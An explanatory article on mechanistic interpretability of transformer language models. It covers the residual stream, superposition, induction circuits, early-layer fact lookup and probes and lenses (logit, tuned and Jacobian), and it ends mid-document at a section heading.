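# Explaining the deeper layers of large language models: what mechanistic interpretability has achieved and what blocks it

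## How does a transformer language model work, and what would explaining it mean?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. These models underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nearly all of them are transformers, a network design from 2017 in which text passes through a stack of layers, several dozen or more in large models. Engineers design the training process but not the abilities it produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases engineers do not understand the mechanisms behind those abilities. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for these mechanisms and tries to explain what a model does by the computations inside it, much as a programmer might try to recover readable source code from a compiled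 program.

Work on explaining transformer language models started with very small ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explained models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, which are one of the two main components of an ordinary transformer. GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before, had 96 layers with both components. Later researchers have tried to extend such explanations to full-size models and their deeper layers.

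### From text to a score for each token

A model first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A lookup table called the embedding then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list is hundreds of numbers long in small models and up to tens of thousands long in large ones. The model keeps one vector at each token position, and each layer adds to it. This running vector is called the residual stream.

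Attention heads move information between positions, and each layer has many heads working in parallel. Each head computes a "query" from the vector at the current position and a "key" from each vector up to and including that position. A mask blocks later positions, so the head can't use text that comes after the current token. A step called softmax turns the dot products of the query with the keys into weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average a third set of projections, the "values", and adds a linear transformation of that average to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head copies from, which the query and key matrices determine, is separable from what it copies, which the value and output matrices determine.

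The MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Each number in the longer list, after the nonlinear function, is the activation of one MLP neuron. A neuron's input weights determine which vectors activate it, and its output weights are the vector it adds to the residual stream, scaled by its activation.

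In the original transformer the nonlinear function was ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Current open models, among them Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, use a gated form called SwiGLU, which *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes as a standard component. Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) gives the formula as

(Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

where x is the incoming vector, W, V and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, ⊗ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. The activation of a SwiGLU neuron is therefore a product of two separate readings of the same vector. It can be large with either sign, and an account of what the neuron responds to has to cover both factors.

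Before each block, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. After the last layer and one more normalisation, the unembedding turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The model does this at every position of the input. To produce a longer reply, it appends one new token at a time and runs again after each.

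### The additive update

For the residual-stream vector x at one position, a layer does the following:

x(l+1) = x(l) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

The attention term depends on the vectors that enter layer l at this position and earlier ones. The MLP term depends on x(l) + attention(l). If we apply the rule from the first layer to the last, the final vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the attention heads and MLP blocks.

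The unembedding assigns each vocabulary token a direction, and the token's score is the dot product of that direction with the final vector. Since the final vector is a sum, the score is the sum of each term's dot product with that direction. The score for "Paris" therefore splits exactly into one number from the embedding, one from each attention head and one from each MLP block. Each MLP block's number splits further into contributions from its neurons.

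A residual stream of only two numbers can illustrate the arithmetic. In this example, which ignores normalisation, "Rome" has the direction (1,0), "Paris" has the direction (0,1), and the stream starts at (1,0).

| Component | Adds | State afterwards | Score of "Rome" | Score of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1,0) | (1,0) | 1 | 0 |
| Attention | (0,1) | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| MLP | (−1,2) | (0,3) | 0 | 3 |

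The two cities have equal scores before the MLP. After it, Paris has a score of 3 and the other city has 0, which softmax turns into a probability of about 95% for Paris, so the MLP determined the answer.

That conclusion covers only direct contributions. Suppose the MLP consists of one neuron, whose activation is the ReLU of the second coordinate and whose output direction is (−1,2). Its activation was 1 because attention had added (0,1). Without the attention step, the neuron stays at 0, the end state is (1,0), and Rome scores higher than Paris. The table credits attention with one point of the Paris score, yet removing attention lowers that score from three to zero. In a model with dozens of layers, the output of every later component can depend in this way on what an earlier one added, and the final sum does not show these dependencies.

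Normalisation slightly complicates the picture. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for a fixed input, it is roughly a linear operation, which researchers can fold into the neighbouring weights, combined with a single scaling factor that multiplies all contributions alike. However, this factor depends on the whole vector, so a component can also shrink the other components' contributions by making the vector longer. Some newer designs depart further from the simple rule. *mHC* (2025) describes models with several parallel residual streams and learned mixing between them, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) cautions that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to such models.

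### Features, neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the model represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations. When it is a direction, the feature's strength is roughly how far the activation vector extends along it. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek text.

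The term "feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. They thought that counting any function of the input as a feature was too broad, and that counting only properties people understand would exclude those that a model has discovered but people haven't. They leaned towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", though they admitted that this was slightly circular.

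In real language models, a single neuron rarely corresponds to a single feature. A neuron that activates strongly on both French text and mentions of dogs would be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives a minimal case with two features and one dimension. One feature adds +1 and the other adds −1. A decoder can recover either feature from the sign, and it fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, the decoder fails on one input in ten thousand.

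Two random directions in a space with many dimensions usually overlap very little. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two random unit vectors in d dimensions lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1 and have equal averages, so each square averages 1/d, and the typical size of a coordinate is 1/√d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) calculates this as about 0.051 for 384 dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine is 1/64, or about 0.016, which puts the two directions within a degree or so of a right angle. Only 4,096 directions can all be exactly perpendicular in such a space, but the number that can fit with every overlap below some small bound grows exponentially with the dimension.

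The overlaps still add up when many features are active at once. If 100 features with random directions are active at full strength, a simple readout of another feature picks up noise of about √100/64, or 0.16, compared with a reading of 1 when that feature is present. With 4,096 active, the noise would be as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active on any one input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that a toy network with two dimensions for five features stored only the two most important ones when features were common, but stored all five, arranged in a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

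We also have reason to expect the residual stream to be crowded in the middle of a deep model. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have already added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. The same number of neurons in later layers have yet to read from it.

But polysemantic neurons alone do not establish superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features whose directions are perpendicular to each other but turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the features do not overlap and no information is lost. Barez and colleagues therefore still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

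### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates one with the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", in which "Dursley" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". A head in one layer records at the position of "urs" that the previous token was "D". At the final "D", a head in a later layer finds that record and copies "urs" forward as the likely next token. The two heads form an induction circuit, which continues any sequence that has occurred earlier in the text.

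Researchers test whether a component matters by interfering with it. Ablation removes a component or a direction, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. Removing the attention step in the two-number example was an ablation, and it changed the output from Paris back to Rome. In a real model, the damage from an ablation doesn't show which function the component serves. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observe that the activations on "The Colosseum is in" carry the language of the sentence, the identity of the landmark and the fact that a location comes next, and ablating a component that serves any of these does damage.

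Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run, which lets the experimenter choose what to vary. If the original prompt is about the Colosseum and in English, patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" change the language. Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 vector at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and put it into the same layer of "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model's answer changed from Rome to Paris.

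Steering strengthens or weakens a chosen direction while the model runs, to change its behaviour in a particular way. When Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers began to focus on the bridge.

### Three things called understanding

People who say they understand part of a model may mean that they can read what a layer represents, explain how the model computed it, or predict what the model will do on new inputs. Someone can do one of these without being able to do the others.

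Reading a vector is the most modest kind of explanation. Lincroft and colleagues inspected their Eiffel Tower vector with a lens, a method that turns a middle-layer activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third, but the model produced "Paris" after the patch. Such a list is evidence of what a vector contains, but it doesn't show what later layers do with it.

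An explanation of the computation has to identify the components involved and what each contributes. For the two-number model, the explanation would be that attention adds (0,1), this activates the neuron, and the neuron adds (−1,2). If the explanation is right, it also covers cases that nobody has tried. For example, if attention added (0,2) on another prompt, the neuron's activation would be 2, the neuron would add (−2,4), and the model would end at (−1,6).

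People can also predict a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Someone who has seen a model name a thousand capitals correctly can reasonably guess how it will do on the next one, but has little basis for predicting how it will handle a different kind of input. Sharkey and colleagues therefore define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The lowest is only that some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations. The highest requires an account that correctly predicts the results of interventions and inputs it was not fitted to.

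Explaining a model is hard even though all the data is available. Anyone with the model's files can read every weight exactly and recompute every activation on any input. In that sense, a complete and true description already exists, but it is billions of numbers long. An explanation would have to be much shorter and still be true.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubted that capable networks have a compact description. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but nobody has found a compact set of rules for playing Go well. Image classifiers had not been compressed below about 100,000 parameters, and the compressed versions were no more readable than the originals. Lillicrap and Kording argued that much of what a capable network learns is a mass of particulars that cannot be compressed, such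 as that balloons are rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. Their argument is stronger against a short description of everything a model has learned than against a short description of how it uses what it has learned. The induction circuit, for example, can be described in two sentences and works on names that were not in the model's training data.

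## Are the first layers really easier to explain than the later ones?

The belief that a network's first layers are the simple ones goes back to image models. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised what the layers of an image classifier responded to and, as Barez and colleagues recount, found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in the deeper ones. Language models seemed to fit the same picture, because the first ones researchers explained had at most two layers. However, a two-layer model differs from the first two layers of a deep model, because its second layer's output goes straight to the unembedding rather than to dozens of further layers.

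### Models with zero, one and two layers

Elhage and colleagues began with a model that has no layers. It turns the current token into a vector and the vector into scores for the next token, so at best it can reproduce how often each token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every transformer, however deep, contains this direct path from embedding to unembedding.

One layer of attention heads adds skip-patterns, which link an earlier token, the current token and a likely next token. If "Israel" occurred earlier and the current token is "K", a head can raise the score of "nes", as in "Knesset". Elhage and colleagues multiplied each head's weights together to get two tables. The first lists how strongly each possible current token attends to each possible earlier token, and the second lists how attending to an earlier token changes the score of every possible next token.

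The tables also predict errors. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", so that the model can complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The second table doesn't depend on the current token, so the head must also raise the scores of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors. But the tables are very large. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the model to that of a large database, where people can understand how a query works but can't hold all the contents in their heads.

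With two layers, heads can build on each other, and the main result is the induction circuit, which completed "Dursley" in the earlier example. On a text of the form "A B ... A", its second head, called the induction head, finds B by matching a query to a key:

1. At B, the first-layer head has added A's identity to the residual stream.
2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query from the current token. It computes its keys from the part of the stream that the first-layer head wrote to, so the key at B matches the query for A.
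3. The induction head therefore attends to B and raises its score.

A single layer can't do this because each key depends only on its token and position, so the key at B would contain no information about A. If there is no earlier A, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and does nothing.

Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, repeated three times. The statistics of English don't help predict such sequences, but the heads still attended to the right places. After publication, they found a bug in their software. The corrected analysis showed a more complicated circuit, in which two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

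### Why the method does not extend to deep models

The small-model analysis works by holding the attention patterns fixed. Each head then becomes a linear operation, and an attention-only model becomes a sum of paths from the input tokens to the output scores. At each layer, a path either goes through one of the H heads or skips the layer, so a model with L layers has (1+H)^L paths. With 12 heads per layer, that makes 13 paths for one layer, 169 for two, and about 2.3 × 10^13 for twelve, the number of layers in the smallest version of GPT-2.

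Having many paths would not make the later layers harder to explain if nearly all of the paths had negligible effects. In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that paths through two heads in a row had little effect on performance. They suspected that such paths matter more in larger models, because the number of possible pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of triples with the cube.

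Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out much of what needs explaining. An induction head is interesting because of where it attends, and that changes with every text, so researchers have to expand the attention scores as well. In the second layer of a model with 12 heads per layer, the query and the key are each a sum of 13 terms, so their product has 169 terms for every head.

MLP blocks remove even this exact form, because a nonlinear function of a sum is not the sum of the function's values. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(m + j − 1), where m is 1 if the first name is "Michael" and j is 1 if the surname is "Jordan". Its activation is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for anyone who shares only one of the names. We can't split that 1 into a part due to "Michael" and a part due to "Jordan". MLP blocks hold about two thirds of an ordinary transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues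 reported much less success with them. They found it hard to form hypotheses about most MLP neurons, except those about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

### What early layers do

The first attention layer has an advantage over all later ones because its possible inputs form a known list. In GPT-2, each input vector is the embedding of one token plus the embedding of one position. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to study GPT-2's first attention layer from its weights alone. The paper splits each attention score into six terms, some depending on the tokens, some on their positions and some on both. When the current token is "tarian", one head's token term ranks "Liber" highest in the whole vocabulary. For "Jackson", another head's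 top three are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The position terms favour nearby tokens, whatever they are. Together, the terms make the layer attend to nearby tokens that belong to the same word or name.

This is the first step of detokenization, in which a model combines the pieces of a word into a representation of the whole word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, give the most detailed causal evidence so far. They took English words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, and split each into two pieces. Then they compared the vector at the last piece, in a layer near the end of the model, with the intact word's vector. The split "po|or" gave nearly the same vector as "poor", with a cosine similarity of 0.91, while "err|or" reached only 0.48 with "error".

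The two words in such a pair share their second piece, so any difference between them must come from the first. Busigin and Pinter patched the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) from the successful word into the failed one. Across 6,409 pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed word's final vector and the successful word's. In pairs that share the first piece, such as "fo|lder" and "fo|od", the same patch closed only 1%, while patching the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one. When Busigin and Pinter turned up the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength, the match with the intact word improved smoothly, which they take as evidence against an all-or-nothing lookup.

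The same two stages appeared in twelve models from eight families, within the first 6–30% of the layers. The number of layers needed depended on how the model represents position. Models with rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each position needed five to ten. The method only works for words that also exist as a single token, which excludes rare words and most names, so it remains open whether models assemble those in the same way. The experiments show what each component supplies, but not how the weights of the thousands of neurons in the MLP produce the combined vector.

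Early layers seem to specialise in recent tokens. Google DeepMind tested this in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from 2023, by cutting texts down to their last few tokens and comparing the resulting vectors with those from the full text. With five tokens left, the vectors were similar in the early layers and became less so until about layer 10. The specialisation is only partial, because the vectors already differed somewhat after the first layer. The vectors for punctuation and common words such as "the" differed more than those for word fragments, perhaps because a model can use punctuation and common words without first joining them to their neighbours.

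### How a model looks up an athlete's sport

*Fact Finding* is the best-documented attempt to explain early MLP layers neuron by neuron. In it, Google DeepMind studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, on prompts such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The team selected 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport the model predicted with more than 50% probability. Names are a good test because a first name or surname alone usually doesn't determine the sport.

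The team divided the computation into three stages. In layers 0 and 1, attention heads bring the first name to the position of the surname. The MLP blocks of layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. Later attention heads, especially one in layer 16, copy the sport to the end of the prompt.

The last stage was easy to explain. The Google DeepMind team replaced everything after the lookup with a linear classifier computed from the weights of the layer-16 head and the unembedding, and accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The first stage was also simple for two-token names, because adding two fixed vectors, one for each token, approximated it well. This left five consecutive MLP blocks that map the sum to one of three sports with 86% accuracy. The team could not explain how this small network worked, even though they had all its weights.

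Two experiments counted against the team's simplest hypothesis, that many neurons each recognise a combination of names directly, like the Michael Jordan neuron above, and then add everything the model has stored about that person. If that were right, the five blocks should work in parallel, but cutting the connections between them reduced performance, so later blocks rely on the results of earlier ones. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person, but when the team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan, the effects were almost uncorrelated between facts. The one moderate correlation was between the years of his NBA draft and his Olympics, perhaps just because both are years.

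A third test measured whether a neuron really combines the two names. If E is the neuron's average value for a given combination, the measure is

E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name + Jordan) − E(Michael + other surname) + E(neither)

This is 0 if the names contribute separately, and 1 for a perfect "Michael and Jordan" detector, since 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For the neurons that directly affected the answer, typically only about 23% of it came from the neuron's own nonlinear function, because earlier layers had already done most of the combining.

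The second hypothesis was that the first few blocks scramble each name into a nearly unique code, which later blocks then look up. A model might do this so that a neuron can respond to two names without also responding to a mixture of them. For example, "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" contain the same four tokens as "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". If a neuron's input is a sum of one number per token, the two basketball players' inputs add up to the same total as those of the two mixed-up names. So if both players' inputs exceed the neuron's threshold, the input for at least one of the mixed-up names must exceed it too.

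The MLP blocks did remove about 60–70% of the linear structure. However, if the layers only scrambled their input, the sport would be unreadable in the intermediate layers, but a linear classifier read it with accuracy that rose gradually from layer to layer. MLP outputs were also larger for known names than for unknown ones, which would not happen if the scrambling were independent of the training data. The team rejected the strong version of the hypothesis and found the weaker version, in which scrambling is only part of what the layers do, extremely hard to test.

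They did find one fairly meaningful neuron, in layer 5, which was more active for baseball players than for others. Removing it raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to the word "External" in "External Links" on Wikipedia.

The team judged that it had "mostly failed" at its ambitious goal and stopped after six or seven person-months. It explains the failure by arguing that memorised facts give a network little structure to exploit. Knowing one athlete's sport doesn't help predict another's, so nothing in training favours an orderly solution. Lillicrap and Kording make a similar argument about particulars that cannot be compressed. The team recommended treating the early lookup as a black box and studying how later layers use its output. However, the study covers one type of fact in one model, and 1,500 athletes provide few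 constraints on five layers with about 10,000 neurons each. The study is evidence that the lookup is hard to explain, but it cannot show that no explanation exists.

### Overlapping detectors early, cleaner neurons in the middle

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, reached a similar result with a different method. They trained classifiers to detect over 100 properties of text from the activations of only a few neurons, using seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For two-word phrases such as "social security", they found many early neurons that seemed to be excellent detectors. On a wider range of text, these neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. But the summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination they observed.

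Phrases suit this kind of superposition because only one two-token phrase can end at each position, so phrases that share a neuron never occur there together. Gurnee and colleagues also found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases. In theory, a neuron needs both properties to distinguish one phrase from many overlapping ones, so they concluded that early layers use substantially more superposition than the rest.

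Gurnee and colleagues found the cleaner neurons, those that appear to respond to only one thing, mostly in the middle layers. One responds to French text, and another to the word "return" only in code written in Go. Switching off a single French neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest. Gurnee and colleagues warn that it is extremely difficult to prove a neuron responds to only one thing, since it may also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text.

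This is the reverse of what work on image models suggested. It also fits poorly with the report by Elhage and colleagues that early neurons were the ones they could form hypotheses about, though the two groups studied different models. Gurnee and colleagues also show that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead. One early neuron had many unrelated triggers, but 16 of its 20 strongest examples in a very large sample were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so it would look as if it responded only to those words.

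### What has changed since 2023

Later work has made explaining the lookup seem somewhat less hopeless. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports "entity cells" in seven models from five families. These are single MLP neurons, mostly in layers 0 to 5, that respond consistently to one person or thing, even when the name is an alias, misspelled or in another language. For many entities, activating the neuron at a placeholder token was enough to make the model recall facts about the entity. That partly contradicts Google DeepMind's view that the lookup can't be traced to particular neurons. But the result holds only for some entities, and finding a neuron that triggers recall of facts about Michael Jordan doesn't by itself explain how later components use its output to produce each fact.

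*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) questions whether MLPs store facts. In models trained on artificial facts, the vector for each subject already contained all of its attributes in superposition, and the MLP only selected the one the question asked for. When the researchers replaced all the facts with new random ones and rewrote the subject vectors to match, the unchanged MLP still answered many questions correctly. It is unclear how far this applies to names like Michael Jordan, which have no embedding of their own, so earlier layers would first have to build the subject vector.

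Other researchers have built such networks instead of analyzing existing ones. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) describe the mechanisms of fact storage as "still unclear" and construct MLPs that store chosen facts. None of this work provides the neuron-by-neuron account that *Fact Finding* sought.

### Distance from the input and from the output

The parts of a model that researchers have explained well, whether early or late, are only a few steps from something whose meaning is already known. Near the input, that is the tokens and their positions, which is why Kamoda and colleagues could interpret GPT-2's first attention layer from its weights. Near the output, it is the vocabulary scores. The last MLP block affects these scores linearly, apart from normalisation, so we can calculate directly which tokens each of its neurons promotes.

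How hard a component is to explain depends more on how many steps its computation takes than on its layer number. The attention head that reads out an athlete's sport is halfway through Pythia, but its output can go straight to the unembedding, and a linear classifier could replace it. The lookup of the sport happens much closer to the input, but it takes five nonlinear blocks in a row, and researchers could not interpret them even though they knew exactly what went in. Early layers are also far from the output, and lenses often give meaningless results there.

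In the middle of a deep model, researchers usually have neither advantage. A neuron in layer 15 of a 32-layer model receives input that fifteen layers of attention and MLP blocks have already shaped, so there is no short list of possible inputs. Sixteen more layers can then transform the neuron's output before it reaches the scores.

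## How can the contents of a middle layer be read?

Researchers read a vector from the middle of a deep model by translating it into something familiar, such as a yes-or-no answer about one property, a ranked list of words or a description in English. They also have to ask whether later layers use the information each method finds.

### Probes

A probe is a classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's activations. The linear classifier that read an athlete's sport from Pythia's early layers was a probe. To build one, a researcher runs the model on texts with known labels, for example positive and negative film reviews, records the activation h at a chosen layer, and fits a matrix W and a vector b so that

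prediction = softmax(W h + b)

matches the labels. If the probe also works on new texts, the activation contains information about the property in a form that a linear function can extract.

That doesn't mean the model uses the information. Suppose we add a third coordinate to the residual stream of the two-number model, and attention sets it to 1 whenever the text is in French. A probe can then detect French perfectly, but if no neuron reads this coordinate and no vocabulary direction includes it, setting it to 0 wouldn't change the model's output. Barez and colleagues add that a probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. A probe with nonlinear layers may also compute the property itself from information that the model never combined.

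One check is a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it reaches 95% accuracy on the real labels and 90% on random ones, its success may say more about the probe's capacity than about the activations. Another check, amnesic probing, tests for use. If w is the probe's direction, the researcher replaces h with

h − (h·w / w·w) w

which removes everything along w, and then looks for a change in the model's behaviour. If the behaviour gets worse, the removed information probably mattered, although the removal may also have damaged something else. If nothing changes, the model may still use the information, because it may have another copy elsewhere. And however well researchers test a probe, it covers only the property they chose in advance.

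### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A lens doesn't require that choice, because it ranks the whole vocabulary. The simplest one is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It treats a middle-layer vector as if it were the last one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding. This can work because layers add to the residual stream, so a direction that one layer writes can survive to the end. But it assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer, and this assumption becomes less accurate further from the output.

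Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a learned correction for each layer l:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h + b_l))

Training adjusts the matrix A_l and the vector b_l until the lens's probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final ones. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the output more reliably than the logit lens did.

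The tuned lens's main fault comes from that training target. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt had the answer "red", which the model could only find by first identifying Mars. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before about 58% of the model's depth, but in the later layers it ranked "Mars" first and then "red". The tuned lens had learned to guess the answer before the model had finished working it out, so it ranked "red" first from 38% onwards and pushed "Mars" down the list.

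In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's A_l was close to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, so nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens came from b_l. Since b_l is the same for every input, the tuned lens's predictions were better in these layers even though it didn't decode the vector any better.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It also corrects for changes between layers, but it does so by measuring how a small change in a middle-layer vector affects the vectors at the end of the model. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output number i changes as input number j increases. For each layer l, the lens uses an average:

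J_l = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

The average covers every position t, the same and all later positions t′, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each from text similar to the model's training data. The result is one square matrix per layer, and the readout is

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

The logit lens is the special case in which J_l is the identity matrix. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues stopped the calculation one layer before the end because the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.

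A case with two coordinates makes the difference clear. As before, "Rome" has the direction (1,0) and "Paris" has (0,1). The vector at some middle layer is (3,0), and the later layers always swap the two coordinates, which they do here by adding (−3,3). The final vector is (0,3), so the model answers "Paris". The logit lens applies the unembedding to (3,0) and reads "Rome". For the J-lens, we first need the derivatives. Raising the first coordinate by 0.1 raises the second final coordinate by 0.1, and the other way round, so

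J = [0 1; 1 0] and J h = (0,3)

and the J-lens reads "Paris", with a score of 3 against 0.

Now suppose that the later layers swap the coordinates on half the prompts and leave them unchanged on the rest. Every entry of the average is then ½, J h is (1.5, 1.5), and the two cities tie. The J-lens detects a direction only if its effect is fairly consistent across contexts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues designed it this way to separate what an activation generally disposes the model to say from how the model uses it on one prompt. As a result, information whose role varies with context may cancel out.

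Average derivatives can work better than a fitted linear map, even though both are linear approximations of the same layers, because a fitted map can pick up results that later layers have yet to compute. Suppose a later neuron outputs 1 if a coordinate is above 1, and 0 otherwise, and that on real texts the coordinate is always 0 or 3. A line fitted to these cases has a slope of ⅓, so the fitted lens shows the neuron's output before the neuron has computed it. The derivative is 0 in both cases, because a tiny change never crosses the threshold, so the J-lens shows nothing. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, gives much the same explanation for the J-lens's advantage, which is that an infinitesimal change is too small to trigger later nonlinear steps.

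*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the averaged Jacobian mathematically to the best linear readout and describes where the two differ. If activations followed a bell curve, the average derivative would equal the slope of the best-fitting line, a result known as Stein's lemma. The two differ in the neuron example because the coordinate takes only two values, both far from the threshold.

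J-lens readouts often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the top word in the readout was "orange" across a range of layers. In the final few layers it changed to "edly", the next token.

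To compare the lenses more systematically, they assembled six sets of prompts for which the model must work out a known word that is in neither the input nor the predicted output, such as the correct spelling of a typo or the rhyme planned for the end of a line. The J-lens recovered these words more reliably than the other two lenses on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. On multi-step factual questions, removing the J-lens's directions changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. However, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. They count this as an advantage, since they did not design it to anticipate the output.

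### How much of an activation the J-lens covers

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, which is its row of the matrix W_U J_l. The dot product of this vector with the activation determines the token's score, apart from normalisation. In the swapping example, the vector for "Paris" is (1,0).

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a weighted sum of enough J-lens vectors can typically reproduce any activation. Such a sum is informative only if the number of vectors is limited. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such point, and the remainder is its non-J-space component.

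To get the figure of 25, the researchers added J-lens vectors to the sum until the next one improved the match no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened after about 25 vectors. These vectors accounted for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations at any layer tested, once the researchers subtracted what the same number of random directions could explain.

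Many vectors together can stand for one broad concept, so 25 vectors should not be counted as 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list that started with "shark", the readout soon contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". With a list of 80 unrelated words, the readout at any comma contained only about six of the words read so far across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer. With 80 words from one category, it contained nearly the whole list after the first few words, including words the model had not read yet.

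### Swapping what the model reports

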